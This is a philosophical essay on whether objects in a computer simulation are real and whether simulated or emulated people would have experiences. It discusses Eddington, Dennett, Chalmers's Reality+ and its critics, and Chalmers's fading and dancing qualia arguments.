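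In *Ordinary Objects* (2007), Amie Thomasson defends the existence of tables against this and similar arguments. She thinks that anyone who understands the word "table" will apply it wherever particles are arranged tablewise, so nothing more is needed for a table to exist. On this view, a table no more competes with its atoms than a pair of gloves competes with the two gloves. Some eliminativists respond by weakening their claim, saying only that tables don't exist in a special philosophers' sense of "exist". Daniel Korman, in *Objects*, finds no good reason to accept even that, and accepting it would make no difference in everyday life.

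Merricks and another eliminativist, Peter van Inwagen, deny that tables exist but make an exception for people. Van Inwagen thinks that particles make up an object only when their activity constitutes a life, so he accepts that cats and people exist. Merricks keeps people because he thinks that conscious people cause things that their atoms would not cause on their own. Van Inwagen's view also makes it unclear what object a simulated person could be, since computers are not alive.

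A more moderate view is that tables exist and are just arrangements of particles. This seems nearly right, but a table cannot be identical to the particles in it at a particular moment. It loses some of them whenever somebody scratches it, and sawing it up for firewood destroys the table but not the particles.

The thing that lasts as long as the table is more like a pattern. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to say which patterns are real, and illustrates it with the Game of Life, a simple computer program. Each cell of a large grid is on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells turn off or stay off. Under these rules, a certain group of five cells, called a *glider*, recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. No cell moves,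 and the rules do not mention gliders, but someone who tracks the gliders can predict what the grid will do with far less work than someone who checks every cell.

Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether the data have a description shorter than a complete list of their elements, even if nobody has found it yet. This can be a matter of degree. Geometry Matters reproduces Tyler Millhouse's six images of a checkerboard with increasing random noise. Each image takes up 65 kilobytes as a plain list of dots. A compression program can shrink the clean one to 1 kilobyte and the next to 19, but cannot shrink the noisiest at all. McAllister notes that Dennett had a second criterion, projectability, which means roughly that a pattern found in some cases can be expected to hold in new ones.

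A table passes both tests easily. It contains about 10²⁷ atoms, but predicting where a cup will come to rest requires only the height of the table top. Dennett's account also explains why people perceive tables and not atoms. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that people learn about their surroundings by extracting real patterns from sensory data, and that the manifest image represents structure in those data. If so, a brain emulation that received the same sensory signals should extract the same patterns and sort its surroundings into tables, cups and people, as we do.

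### The table in the memory chip

A complete description of a dining room in terms of particles and fields contains no solid brown table, yet we sit down at one every day. So even though a complete description of a memory chip contains no such table either, it does not follow that a simulated person could not encounter one. The objection that a simulated table "is only numbers in a memory chip" assumes that people can encounter only what appears in the lowest-level description of their surroundings. Even an eliminativist, who thinks that strictly we sit down at particles arranged tablewise, has to agree that this makes no difference to everyday life.

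The objection also stops at an odd level of description. Physically, a chip contains small electric charges, which engineers describe as ones and zeros because this makes the computer easier to understand. Someone who says the chip contains numbers has already accepted one higher-level description, so they need a reason to reject a further one, in which the program has put a table next to a window.

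A critic might find such a reason in how the two tables are built. The particles that make up an ordinary table are where the table is. The charges for a simulated table may be scattered across several chips, and they could not hold anything up. The simulated hand stops at the simulated table because the program compares their positions and keeps them from overlapping. So the charges seem only to represent a table, not to compose one. This difference could matter to whether the simulated table is real, as Chalmers thinks it is. It matters less to whether somebody could experience it as a table, because that depends on the signals that reach the simulated brain, and the program can supply the right ones wherever the charges are.

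The comparison with Eddington's table applies to video games as well as it does to emulated people, yet hardly anybody thinks that a game character sees anything. A table in a game can block a character's path and hold up a lamp, and an engineer who opened the console would again find only charges. If someone objected that the character cannot see the table because the table is all numbers, we could answer that our tables are all particles. The comparison therefore rebuts a bad argument against the possibility of living in a computed world, without giving any reason to think that anybody does.

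Eddington had to bring in a mind to get from specks to a solid table. Someone who says that a table is solid *for us*, whatever physicists find in it, also assumes that we have experiences. That is a safe assumption about us, but whether a simulated person has experiences is the question in dispute.

### Whether pain is like solidity

A defender of simulated minds might give the same reply about the mind itself. Nobody finds pain in a list of voltages, but nobody finds it in a list of neural firings either, and people still have pain. This is a fair answer to someone who merely points at the voltages, because the same objection would apply equally to brains.

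But many philosophers think that pain and solidity are related to physics in different ways. Physicists can explain solidity completely. Under the *exclusion principle*, no two electrons can be in the same state. When a hand presses on a table, the electrons at the two surfaces would have to move into states of higher energy to overlap, so the surfaces resist. This is a better explanation than Eddington's shuttlecock. In 1967, Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved mathematically that the principle keeps large amounts of matter from collapsing. Someone who knew only the particles and their laws could in principle work out that hands don't go through tables, and there would then be nothing left to explain about why tables are solid.

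A physiologist might explain a burn in the same way, by following signals from the nerves in the skin to the brain and back to the muscles that pull the hand away. This explanation could account for everything the pain does, including the cry of "Ow!", but it still seems to make sense to ask why the burn hurts. Joseph Levine called this problem the *explanatory gap* in 1983. Thomas Nagel had traced a similar difficulty to the fact that each experience belongs to a particular point of view.

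Sellars suggests how the difference may have arisen. When Descartes and others described matter as colourless particles, they moved colour out of the ice cube and into the mind of the person looking at it. Sellars imagines Descartes objecting that if we now say the sensation of pink is also nothing but particles, we remove pink from the world altogether and can no longer explain how anything even appears pink. Physicists could explain tables without explaining how they look because they could leave the look to the mind, but someone explaining the mind can't set the look aside in this way.

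For Sellars himself, the trouble was again that pink seems to have no gaps. Every region of a pink expanse is pink, but a group of neurons is made up of single neurons, which are not groups. He thought that the problem of Eddington's two tables recurred inside the head. This version of the argument is not very convincing, because our experience might have gaps that we fail to notice. A television shows an even pink using separate red, green and blue dots that viewers do not see. But this reply would only explain why pink seems smooth, and leaves the question of why there is any appearance of pink.

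Sellars argues that thoughts are easier to fit into the physical description. We think of them by analogy with speech, in terms of the parts they play. He compares this to following a foreign chess match by telegraph, where we know the moves without knowing what the pieces are made of or what shape they are. We might know thoughts in the same way, so a thought could turn out to be entirely a process in the brain. Sellars adds that computers can do things analogous to speech. On his account, it should be much easier for a simulated person to *think* that there is a brown table in the room than to see brown.

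Disputes about "pain" are also harder to settle by defining the word than disputes about "solid". In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers discusses William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the far side. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel, but the argument ends once they agree on what "going round" means. Eddington and Stebbing's dispute over the plank is largely of this kind, since they agreed about the atoms and both expected the floor to hold. Even if Karnofsky and Caplan agreed to use "pain" for what they themselves feel when they burn a hand, they would still disagree about whether the emulated person at the stove feels it.

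Functionalists hold that a full explanation of what pain does leaves nothing out, and that the further question of why it hurts is confused. Other physicalists say that pain is identical to some brain process and that identities don't need explaining, just as it makes no sense to ask why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. Either answer might be right, and our failure to understand why a brain process hurts does not prove that pain is something more than a physical process. But both answers depend on further claims about the mind, while physics alone is enough to explain the table.

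In 1938 Eddington told the Moral Sciences Club that physicists know only the structure of the world, meaning the relations between things, but that we know ourselves to be more than structure because we are conscious. If he was right, this is a problem for anyone who uses his tables to defend simulated minds, because structure is what an emulation copies. But he treated his claim about consciousness as certain and did not argue for it, and a functionalist would deny it.

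Physicists can calculate how stiff a new material will be before anyone has made it, but nobody can calculate from a computer's design whether the program running on it would be in pain. We don't need such a calculation for ourselves, because we notice when we are in pain. But an outsider looking at an emulation would need a theory of which physical systems feel pain, and the physics that describes objects like tables doesn't provide one.

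## Whether the things in a simulated world are real

Karnofsky's Alice moved into a simulated world as an adult. Suppose she has a neighbour, Beth, who has lived there since birth, and that both women have experiences. Every morning Beth drinks a cup of coffee, believing that it is coffee and that it is hot. Most people's first reaction is that both beliefs are false, because only a computer is there. If so, Beth's life might feel ordinary, but she would be wrong about nearly everything in it.

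In *The Matrix*, a child who seems to bend a spoon with his mind tells Neo that there is no spoon. In *Reality+*, Chalmers (2022) says the child should have told Neo that there is a digital spoon. Chalmers (2003) admits in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that he had thought differently until recently, when he still found it quite obvious that a brain in a vat, fed by a computer, would be wrong about almost everything around it.

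### A claim about what things are made of

Chalmers writes "matrix", with a small *m*, for any artificially designed computer simulation of a world. His *Matrix Hypothesis* says that our minds receive their inputs from a matrix and send their outputs to it, and always have done. Philosophers usually treat this as a sceptical hypothesis, meaning one that we can't rule out and that would make most of our beliefs false. Chalmers argues that it amounts to three claims about the world, none of which would have that effect:

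- Computation underlies the particles and forces that physicists study.
- Beings outside our space and time created our world.
- Our minds lie outside physical space and time, and exchange signals with our bodies.

Electrons would still exist if physicists found that they consist of bits, just as molecules exist even though they consist of atoms. Many religious people think that a creator outside space and time made the world, and Descartes thought that our minds are not physical, but these beliefs did not lead them to conclude that tables do not exist.

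Chalmers also claims that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world. Anyone who accepts all these claims accepts the Matrix Hypothesis, that their mind exchanges signals with an artificial simulation. Chalmers thinks the reverse is also true. So if Beth learns that a computer runs her world, she should change her mind about what coffee is ultimately made of and who made the world, but she should still believe that her coffee is real. The claim about minds doesn't apply to Beth, because her brain is part of the program. Chalmers says his conclusion still holds for people like her, provided that computation is enough for a mind.

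The argument that simulated things are real is weakest where it moves from a simulation of physical processes to the processes themselves. A simulated kidney cleans nobody's blood, so it is unclear why simulated coffee should be coffee. Chalmers answers with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics, with an element for every particle, could turn out to underlie real physics. The second is that it doesn't matter how the computation is carried out or whether anyone intended it as a simulation. He adds that the computation must be connected in the right way to someone's experiences. If nobody is connected to it, he says, it is simply a simulation. This answers the kidney objection quite well, since a simulated kidney could clean the blood of somebody whose blood was part of the same program.

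A critic can still reject the first principle. A reviewer of *Reality+* (2022) in the journal *Philosophy* asks why the correct physics should not depend on a particular substrate, and whether being a real quark might involve something scientists cannot detect. If so, a simulation could reproduce everything physicists measure and still leave that out.

### A cup of coffee in two worlds

Chalmers's answer depends on *structuralism* about the physical world, the view that a physical theory tells us only about structure, meaning the mathematical patterns in things and what they cause, and that anything with the right structure makes the theory true. *Précis of Reality+* gives a short argument using light. Photons are whatever plays the photon role, and if we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role. In that case, photons are digital entities, and they exist. Chalmers then extends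 the argument to our physical theories in general. They would be true in an unsimulated universe, and a perfect simulation of that universe has the same structure, so they would be true in the simulation too.

It is easier to judge this with one object, so take the cup in Beth's kitchen and a similar cup in ours.

Our coffee is hot because its molecules are moving about fast. Physicists recognise temperature by what it does. Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, makes the liquid in a thermometer expand, and can burn a tongue. A cup left on a table cools roughly according to Newton's law,

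T = T_room + (T_start − T_room) × e^(−kt),

where t is the time and k depends on the cup. If the coffee starts at 85°C in a room at 20°C, and k is 0.03 per minute, then after twenty minutes it is at 20 + 65 × e^(−0.6), or about 56°C.

In a perfect simulation of cooling coffee, the program tracks every molecule, and the stored values that represent the molecules' speeds change as the speeds would in real coffee. The memory chips may stay at 40°C throughout, but Beth, who lives in the simulation, sees her thermometer drop from 85°C to 56°C, and she burns her tongue if she drinks too soon. If being hot is whatever property has these effects, then her coffee is hot.

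Our cup is also on the table, and location has a role too. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, his 2024 replies to critics, Chalmers describes this role in three parts. Location changes continuously as things move, things that are closer together interact more, and things tend to look as far away as they are. The program gives Beth's cup coordinates, which pass through all the values in between when she carries it to the window. The cup warms a hand near it but not one across the room, and it looks smaller from the door. The positions of the charges in the computer have no part in this role.

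Coffee also keeps people awake, because caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during the day and makes us sleepy. If Beth's simulated brain includes these receptors, simulated caffeine can block them. A living brain in a vat would need real caffeine, or something that imitated its effects.

Finally, coffee looks brown and tastes bitter. It fills these roles by causing experiences in someone, so Beth's coffee fills them only if she really has those experiences. It would make her thermometer read 56°C even if she didn't have them.

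The example assumes a perfect simulation, and most real ones would take shortcuts. To save computation, a program could store the coffee's temperature as a single number and lower it by Newton's formula, without simulating any molecules. Chalmers says the coffee would still exist and have its shape, colour and position, but the scientific beliefs of the simulation's inhabitants about molecules might be false. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, objects that virtual objects always copy their originals selectively. This fairly describes every virtual object so far. It does not refute the argument about perfect copies, but it means that each shortcut of the kind Bostrom recommends is likely to leave the inhabitants with fewer true beliefs.

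A simulation could leave out most of the world it appears to contain. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation of a single city, where people who cross the boundary cease to exist and later reappear with false memories of a trip. Most of what they believed about the rest of the world would be false. Chalmers replies that such a simulation would be hard to keep small. If a New Yorker comes home with detailed memories of San Francisco, those memories have to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is a detailed simulation of San Francisco. The same goes for video calls and news reports. His argument seems right for a modern city full of travellers, but less so for an isolated village or a simulation that lasts only a few minutes.

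It is also hard to say which bits are the cup. Chalmers thinks this is no worse than asking which part of the quantum wave function is a chair. But the cup may be stranger than a chair in one respect, since the program could copy its data to another machine and delete the original without Beth noticing. Fraser, in the journal *Metaphysics*, points out that Chalmers therefore needs digital objects that can survive having all their data replaced at once, and finds no analogy among physical objects. An ordinary table can survive having its particles replaced gradually, but not losing them all at once. Still, this problem is about what sort of object the cup is, and it gives Beth little reason to doubt that she has one.

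### Five senses of "real"

Someone who says Beth's coffee isn't real could mean several things. Chalmers distinguishes five senses of "real" in *Reality+*, and Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, explains how they apply to a lifelong simulation and to the objects people encounter through a headset. The five senses apply to Beth's coffee as follows.

| "It is real" means | Coffee for a lifelong inhabitant | Coffee for a headset user |
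|---|---|---|
| It exists | Yes, as a digital object | Yes, as a digital object |
| It has causal powers | Yes | Yes |
| It does not depend on anyone's mind | Yes | Yes |
| It is roughly as people believe it to be | Yes, for the most part | Yes, if the user knows that it is virtual |
| It is genuine coffee | Yes | No |

Chalmers thinks having four of the five kinds of reality is enough to call headset objects real, and speaks of "80% realism". Koch disagrees. Suppose two people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out scenes from *The Lord of the Rings*. They exist, they can affect things, they do not depend on anyone's mind, and no adult watching is fooled. But they are not really Gandalf and Frodo, so something can have the first four kinds of reality and still be part of a fiction.

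This is a good objection to Chalmers's view of headsets, because a person who visits a virtual café mainly wants to know whether the coffee is coffee. It doesn't affect Beth, because Koch grants, for the sake of argument, that things in a perfect and permanent simulation are real in all five senses. The same pattern of bits can be genuine coffee for Beth and not for a visitor because they mean different things by "coffee".

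### Born in the simulation, or moved there

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam did the most to shape this part of the debate. In 1975 he imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When people on Twin Earth say "water", they refer to XYZ, so they aren't making a mistake about H₂O, which they have never come across. Similarly, Beth's word "coffee" refers to what she and everyone around her have always drunk. She is right when she says there is coffee in the cup, and we are also right when we look at the computer and say there is no coffee in it, because our word refers to something else.

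In 1981 Putnam argued from this that we can know we are not brains in vats. If someone has always been a brain in a vat, their word "brain" refers to things in the world they perceive, and they are not one of those things. So they can't truthfully say "I am a brain in a vat". Chalmers thinks this may be correct about the word "brain" but achieves little, because we can instead ask whether our minds exchange signals with a computer simulation, and words like "computer" and "mind" are general enough to mean the same inside and outside a simulation.

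Putnam also suggested that a lifelong brain in a vat might have true beliefs about processes in the computer, because its thoughts refer to what causes them. Chalmers agrees with the conclusion but not the reason, because a causal link to the computer does not guarantee that Beth's word "coffee" refers to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists had plenty of causal contact with fires, but "phlogiston", their word for the substance they thought explained burning, referred to nothing. Chalmers relies instead on the idea that if we discovered that physics was computational, we would say coffee had turned out to be made of bits.

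The reviewer in *Philosophy* suspects that Chalmers has only changed the meaning of a word. Suppose a sceptic reserves "table" for unsimulated tables and invents the word "tabby" for anything that does what a table does. The sceptic and Chalmers then agree that there is a tabby in the room and that they don't know whether it is simulated. They differ only over whether to call it a table. This is a strong objection if the aim is to defeat scepticism, because we still wouldn't know whether our world is simulated. It matters less for Beth, because the truth of her belief depends on what *she* means by "table", and she has never used the word for anything outside her world.

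Alice's case differs because she learned her words outside the simulation. Chalmers imagines that somebody secretly connected him yesterday to a simulation in which he visits a casino in Las Vegas. He thinks he is in Las Vegas, but he is in a laboratory in Tucson. His belief is false because he has spent most of his life outside the simulation, so his words refer to things there. By Chalmers's own standards, then, Alice's friend was partly right about the mountainside. It exists, and Alice can walk on it, but it is not what either of them has always meant by a mountainside. Alice knows where she is, though, so she need not hold any false belief about it. Her words would presumably shift if she stayed long enough, as an emigrant's do, and after fifty years as Beth's neighbour she might mean by "coffee" what Beth means.

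Chalmers compares this with a case in which somebody has just created both the simulation and the person, complete with memories. The person's beliefs about the present would then be mostly true and their beliefs about the past mostly false. After a recent move, the reverse is true. An emulation from a brain scan falls somewhere between the two. The childhood Alice remembers really happened and caused her memories, but the program now running did not exist at the time. She is right to say that *she* was there only if the emulation is the same person as the woman who was scanned.

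### Whether there is space in a computer

Terry Horgan, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, thinks that even Beth would be badly wrong about her world. According to Chalmers, who replied to him in 2024, Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties such as shape and distance, which we attribute to the things around us. A brain in a vat has the same experience and makes the same attributions, but the things around it don't have those properties. This argument builds on Horgan's work with John Tienson. Horgan and Tienson (2002) opposed the common view that what a mental state feels like is independent of what it is about. If the feel of seeing a round cup determines what roundness is, then Beth can't mean some digital property by "round" merely because that property plays the right role.

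Chalmers gives this intuition some weight. He uses the Garden of Eden as a picture of how the world appears to us. In Eden, apples have a simple, primitive redness spread over their surfaces, and objects sit in a single absolute space that contains everything. Physicists have taught us that apples have no such redness, but we are still correct to call them red. They have also taught us that space is not Euclidean and that lengths depend on the observer's motion, but the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. Our world therefore lacks the space of Eden, as Beth's may, and this doesn't make our ordinary beliefs false.

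Horgan accepts much the same account of colour but doesn't extend it to space. He says there are limits on what could count as space, and that digital properties fall outside them. One proposed limit is that spatial properties must belong to objects we perceive, and he thinks people in a simulation perceive no genuine objects. Chalmers finds these limits unclear and argues that Beth does perceive objects, namely digital ones. Unless Horgan has a separate reason to deny this, his limit comes close to assuming his conclusion.

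But relativity may not be a very good precedent for Chalmers. At the scale of a kitchen, space as Einstein describes it is almost the same as space as it looks, and the cup really is near the spoon. In a simulation, the charges that store the cup and the spoon might be in different buildings. A closer precedent is the idea, which some physicists take seriously, that space emerges from something non-spatial. Chalmers says that if physicists confirmed this, they would conclude that space consists of something non-spatial, not that there is no space. They probably would, and that would help his case considerably, but the idea is still speculative.

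*Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* raises a related objection, that some truths about spatial distance are necessary but need not apply to other relations with the same causal profile. For example, the straight-line distance from the cup to the door can't be greater than the distance from the cup to the spoon plus the distance from the spoon to the door. Numbers in a program need not follow this rule, and some video games deliberately break it with portals. A structuralist can reply that numbers that broke the rule would not properly play the role of space. But even in a simulation that follows the rule, it would hold only because the programmers arranged it, whereas in real space it seems to hold whatever anyone does.

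Christopher Peacocke, a philosopher at Columbia University, argues that this role fails to define space. He describes a world with two dimensions of space in which the only events are sounds. Each sound affects only sounds of similar pitch, and sounds can move gradually up and down in pitch as they travel. Pitch therefore satisfies the conditions about motion and interaction, yet nobody would call it a direction in space. Peacocke concludes that the condition about perception must be what distinguishes space from pitch. But that condition mentions spatial experience, and he thinks we can explain what makes an experience spatial only by referring to space, which would make the definition circular.

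Chalmers replies that there is no circle, because spatial experience is about the space of Eden, whereas the role picks out ordinary space. He thinks that even without Eden we can recognise a spatial experience before we know what space is. He also alters Peacocke's example so that we discover that one of *our* three dimensions was pitch all along, and that pitch was causing our experiences of it. He thinks we would then say that this dimension of space was partly made of pitch. He finds the case less clear if pitch played no part in our spatial perception.

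This defence is reasonable, but it relies more on experience. Beth's cup counts as being on the table partly because it looks to her as if it is there. In *On Phenomenal Functionalism about the Properties of Virtual and Non-virtual Objects*, Ney (2020) challenges Chalmers's reliance on the idea that the experiences an object typically causes determine its properties. If she is right, Chalmers will need a purely physical role for space, and Peacocke's example shows how hard it is to find one.

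Peacocke also thinks we can know that we are not in a simulation. When we see a cube, our seeing it is evidence that there is a cube, and he holds that there are no cubes in a simulation. Chalmers answers with an example. Suppose you know that nine out of ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms, and you are looking at a real one. You should still be 90 per cent confident that it is a hologram. Likewise, if Beth and an unsimulated woman both knew that most people like them were simulated, they should be equally doubtful about whether they were in a simulation.

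### What a surgeon would find

Whether people in a simulated world could learn about their minds by opening skulls, as we have, depends on the program's design. Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, considers a design common in research on artificial life, in which one set of rules governs the environment and another governs what the creatures in it think and decide. He supposes that the creatures evolve enough intelligence to do physics, find laws that cover everything around them, and begin to suspect that the same laws cover them. If they looked inside their heads, he writes, they would "just find an empty box", because their thinking follows the other set of rules, in a computer in another universe, where they cannot observe it.

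These creatures would probably conclude that their minds were non-material, and as far as their own physics goes, they would be right. Descartes' dualism would describe them well, though it is false of us if our brains produce our minds.

Beth's case is different because the program simulates her brain in the same way as her kitchen, so a surgeon who opened her skull would find neurons. If the surgeon stimulated them with an electrode, she might report a tingling or a flash of light, as Penfield's patients did. Scientists in Beth's world could gather the same physiological evidence as our scientists, and it would be no more misleading than ours.

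Chalmers suggests that the designers of a simulated world for a living brain in a vat should put a simulated brain in the simulated head, at least so that doctors in the simulation find one when they look inside. If the simulated brain starts in the same state as the living one and receives the same inputs, the two will remain in matching states, apart from random events. The designers could let either brain control the simulated body, and nobody in the simulation would notice a difference. But if computation is enough for a mind, there would be two minds thinking the same thoughts, and the person might wonder which was theirs.

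Alice may well be more like the creatures with empty heads. If her virtual body is as crude as Karnofsky expects, her brain might run as a separate program that exchanges signals with it, and her virtual skull might be empty. A surgeon could push an electrode into it without her feeling anything. Wine would not make her drunk, and a blow to the head would not knock her out, unless somebody had programmed those effects. She could still enjoy her breakfast and the view. But in the kind of simulated life that takes the least computing power, a curious person could notice that wine didn't affect her and discover that her mind was not where ours seem to be.

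### Coffee that nobody tastes

Almost everything so far has assumed that Beth has experiences, and simulation realism gives no independent reason to believe it. In 2003 Chalmers said he was neutral on whether computation is enough for consciousness. That question arises for Beth but not for the people in his main examples, who, like Neo, have minds outside the simulation.

If neither Beth nor anyone else in her world has experiences, there are no experiences for the program to be connected to, and by Chalmers's condition it is only a simulation. On that account, the coffee in Beth's kitchen is real only if somebody in her world is conscious, so we can't use the coffee as evidence that Beth is conscious.

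Perhaps that condition is too strict, since a digital object can exist without anyone observing it. *Virtual Realism* (2019) argues that if Chalmers is right about a cat in virtual reality, he should say the same about the objects in scientific simulations. A hurricane in a weather model would then be a real digital object, even though nobody supposes that the model has inhabitants. If so, it takes very little for a simulated thing to be real.

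Chalmers thinks that structure settles questions about coffee but not questions about consciousness. In his 2024 replies he describes himself as a structuralist "about the physical world but not about consciousness". Stoljar argues in *Chalmers v Chalmers* that these positions are inconsistent. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers denies that structuralism and dualism, as philosophers usually understand them, are in tension. He can treat the two cases differently for the same reason that pain seems harder to explain than solidity. A functionalist would disagree and say that the right structure gives Beth both the coffee and its taste. The argument about coffee can't establish this, so the functionalist needs a separate argument about minds.

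The same gap affects Beth's beliefs about other people. Chalmers thinks that "coffee" refers to something different inside a simulation, but that some words, including "friend" and "experience", do not. When Beth says that she has friends, she means people with minds. Her belief would be false if they were programs that only behaved like friends, even if her beliefs about the cups in her kitchen were true. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, suggests that scepticism about the external world may be two problems with different solutions, one about knowledge that depends on other minds and one about knowledge that doesn't.

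Simulators might have reasons to build worlds with only one conscious person, because such worlds would cause less suffering and might take fewer resources to run. Chalmers points out that a conscious person would still be unlikely to live in one unless there were a huge number of them. If there were a million simulations with one conscious person each and one simulation with a billion, the shared world would have a thousand times as many conscious people as all the others combined.

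## Thought experiments that lead from a brain to a simulation

Whether Beth tastes her coffee depends on whether a program can have experiences. Nobody could settle that by inspecting the program or by asking her. Some philosophers instead start with a living person, who certainly has experiences, and imagine a series of changes that turn the person's brain into a computer. If none of the changes could take the experiences away, the computer should have them too.

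### One neuron at a time

The best-known argument of this kind is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers defends *organisational invariance*, the principle that if a system has experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind.

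Chalmers specifies a system's functional organisation by listing its components, the states each component can be in, and how each one's next state depends on the current states of the others and on signals from outside. He leaves out what the components are made of, so neurons and chips could share an organisation. The description is detailed enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Two systems that share an organisation at that level of detail, and are in matching states, are *functional isomorphs*.

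Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, called Robot, feels nothing at all. Chalmers then imagines the following:

1. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters turn the electrical and chemical signals from neighbouring neurons into digital ones, and turn the chip's output back again.
2. The surgeon replaces the neuron next to it. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so only the chips at the edge of the silicon region need converters.
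3. This continues until all of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons have gone, and the result is a copy of Robot.
4. His behaviour stays the same throughout, because every part does what the old part would have done.
5. Since he has experiences at the start and Robot has none, experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade over many.

If the person's experience vanished all at once, a whole field of vivid experience would depend on one neuron. The surgeon could switch the experience on and off by swapping that neuron in and out. Chalmers finds this very implausible, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

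To test the other possibility, Chalmers imagines a half-replaced version of himself, called Joe, at a basketball game. Chalmers would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear a roaring crowd and perhaps have a bad headache. Joe sees a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels a slight twinge. But Joe says the uniforms are bright red, and he complains about the noise. He is sincere, because he also judges that he is having these experiences, at least if judgment comes from the brain's organisation. So Joe is conscious, rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the idea that Robot has experiences. He offers this as a reason to think silicon isomorphs would in fact be conscious, but accepts that it proves nothing about what is logically possible.

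John Searle had described the halfway stage differently. In his version, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that the patient could not form this new belief or start to panic, because either would make some difference to his remaining neurons, and they are doing exactly what they would have done anyway. This is convincing unless beliefs can change without any change in the brain.

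Karnofsky gives a shorter version on Cold Takes. He says that if he noticed his thoughts growing dimmer, he might remark on it, and his behaviour would change. But his behaviour cannot change, so he would not notice anything. At the end, somebody lifts the connected digital neurons out of his head and feeds them signals directly, which makes him a simulation. He concludes that there would have been "no diminished consciousness, no muted feelings". But people can fail to notice real changes, so Karnofsky needs Chalmers's further premise that a rational, attentive person would notice so large a change in their own experience.

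### Flipping a switch

If the fading argument works, it shows that Robot has experiences, but they might be unlike ours. Perhaps Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red. The argument wouldn't rule this out, because somebody in a halfway case who saw purple and called it "red" could still be right about how vivid it was and how many shades there were.

In a second argument for this case, Chalmers supposes that Robot does see blue and compares brains in which the surgeon has replaced 10 per cent of the neurons, 20 per cent, and so on. Red cannot become blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one step must change the colour noticeably. The brains on either side of that step differ in only a tenth of their neurons.

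The surgeon now builds the silicon version of that tenth, installs it as a backup beside the living tissue, and adds a switch that connects one circuit or the other to the rest of the brain. If somebody flips the switch back and forth while the person looks at an apple, the colour the person experiences will jump back and forth too. Chalmers calls this *dancing qualia*. The person doesn't notice or react, because both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain. Chalmers thought this even harder to accept than Joe's situation, since the change is sudden and happens while the person is paying full attention.

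He adds that the molecules in our brains are always changing while the functions stay the same. If such changes could alter the colours we experience without our noticing, our own qualia might be dancing now.

The dancing argument can't exclude a shift to a barely different shade, or a change at the edge of vision where nobody is paying attention, but neither would make life much less ordinary. It also has trouble with speed, which is more relevant to emulations because they might run much faster or slower than a brain. A surgeon couldn't connect a circuit that ran at a thousand times the speed of its neighbours. Chalmers answers that the experiment would still work on a slowed-down version, so experience could differ only if speed by itself changed what red looks like, which he finds arbitrary.

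Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that a person could miss the switch. He argues that introspection could easily fail to detect a real difference if the signals that reach the front of the brain are exactly the same. The argument holds even for someone who is staring at the apple. To notice that the apple used to be red, a person has to compare it with a memory, and flipping the switch does not change the input to the parts of the brain that make the comparison.

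Chalmers has become less sure of the dancing argument. In *The Conscious Mind* he thought it the more powerful of the two, but Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers now prefers the fading argument. This weakens the case that simulated life would be ordinary, because only the dancing argument is about what experiences are like.

### Doubts about Joe

Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that such patients have damaged reasoning and make things up, whereas Joe reasons as well as anybody. According to Mogensen, Ned Block objects that this begs the question. Nearly everything Joe believes about his experience is false, which looks like a fault in Joe, and calling him healthy because his functions are normal assumes that only the functions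 matter.

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel also think it reasonable to doubt what someone halfway through neuron replacement would say about their experience. Anyone who denies that Robot has experiences already disregards Robot's claims to have them, and Joe is halfway to being Robot. Chalmers can answer that Joe is conscious, and that conscious people usually know roughly what they are experiencing. But we know the second claim to be true only of people who have all their neurons.

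Chalmers suggests that somebody might one day install the switch and try it. The subject would report a constant red, which Chalmers thinks would be hard to dispute as evidence. But the design of the experiment guarantees that report, whether or not the colour the subject sees changes. The report could show that the chips were good copies, but not what the subject saw.

Mogensen gives the most careful reply for someone who accepts that the chips would work but still thinks Robot feels nothing. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and only activity in living tissue counts. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this with replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether the statue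 is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else. Similarly, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe has Chalmers's vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a faded one. He would therefore not be a conscious person with false beliefs about his experience.

Mogensen also has an answer for people who insist that experience must stop at an exact point. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing fades, but the last legible sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. Perhaps whatever carries Joe's experience could fade in the same way, while the uniforms looked bright red to him until the end.

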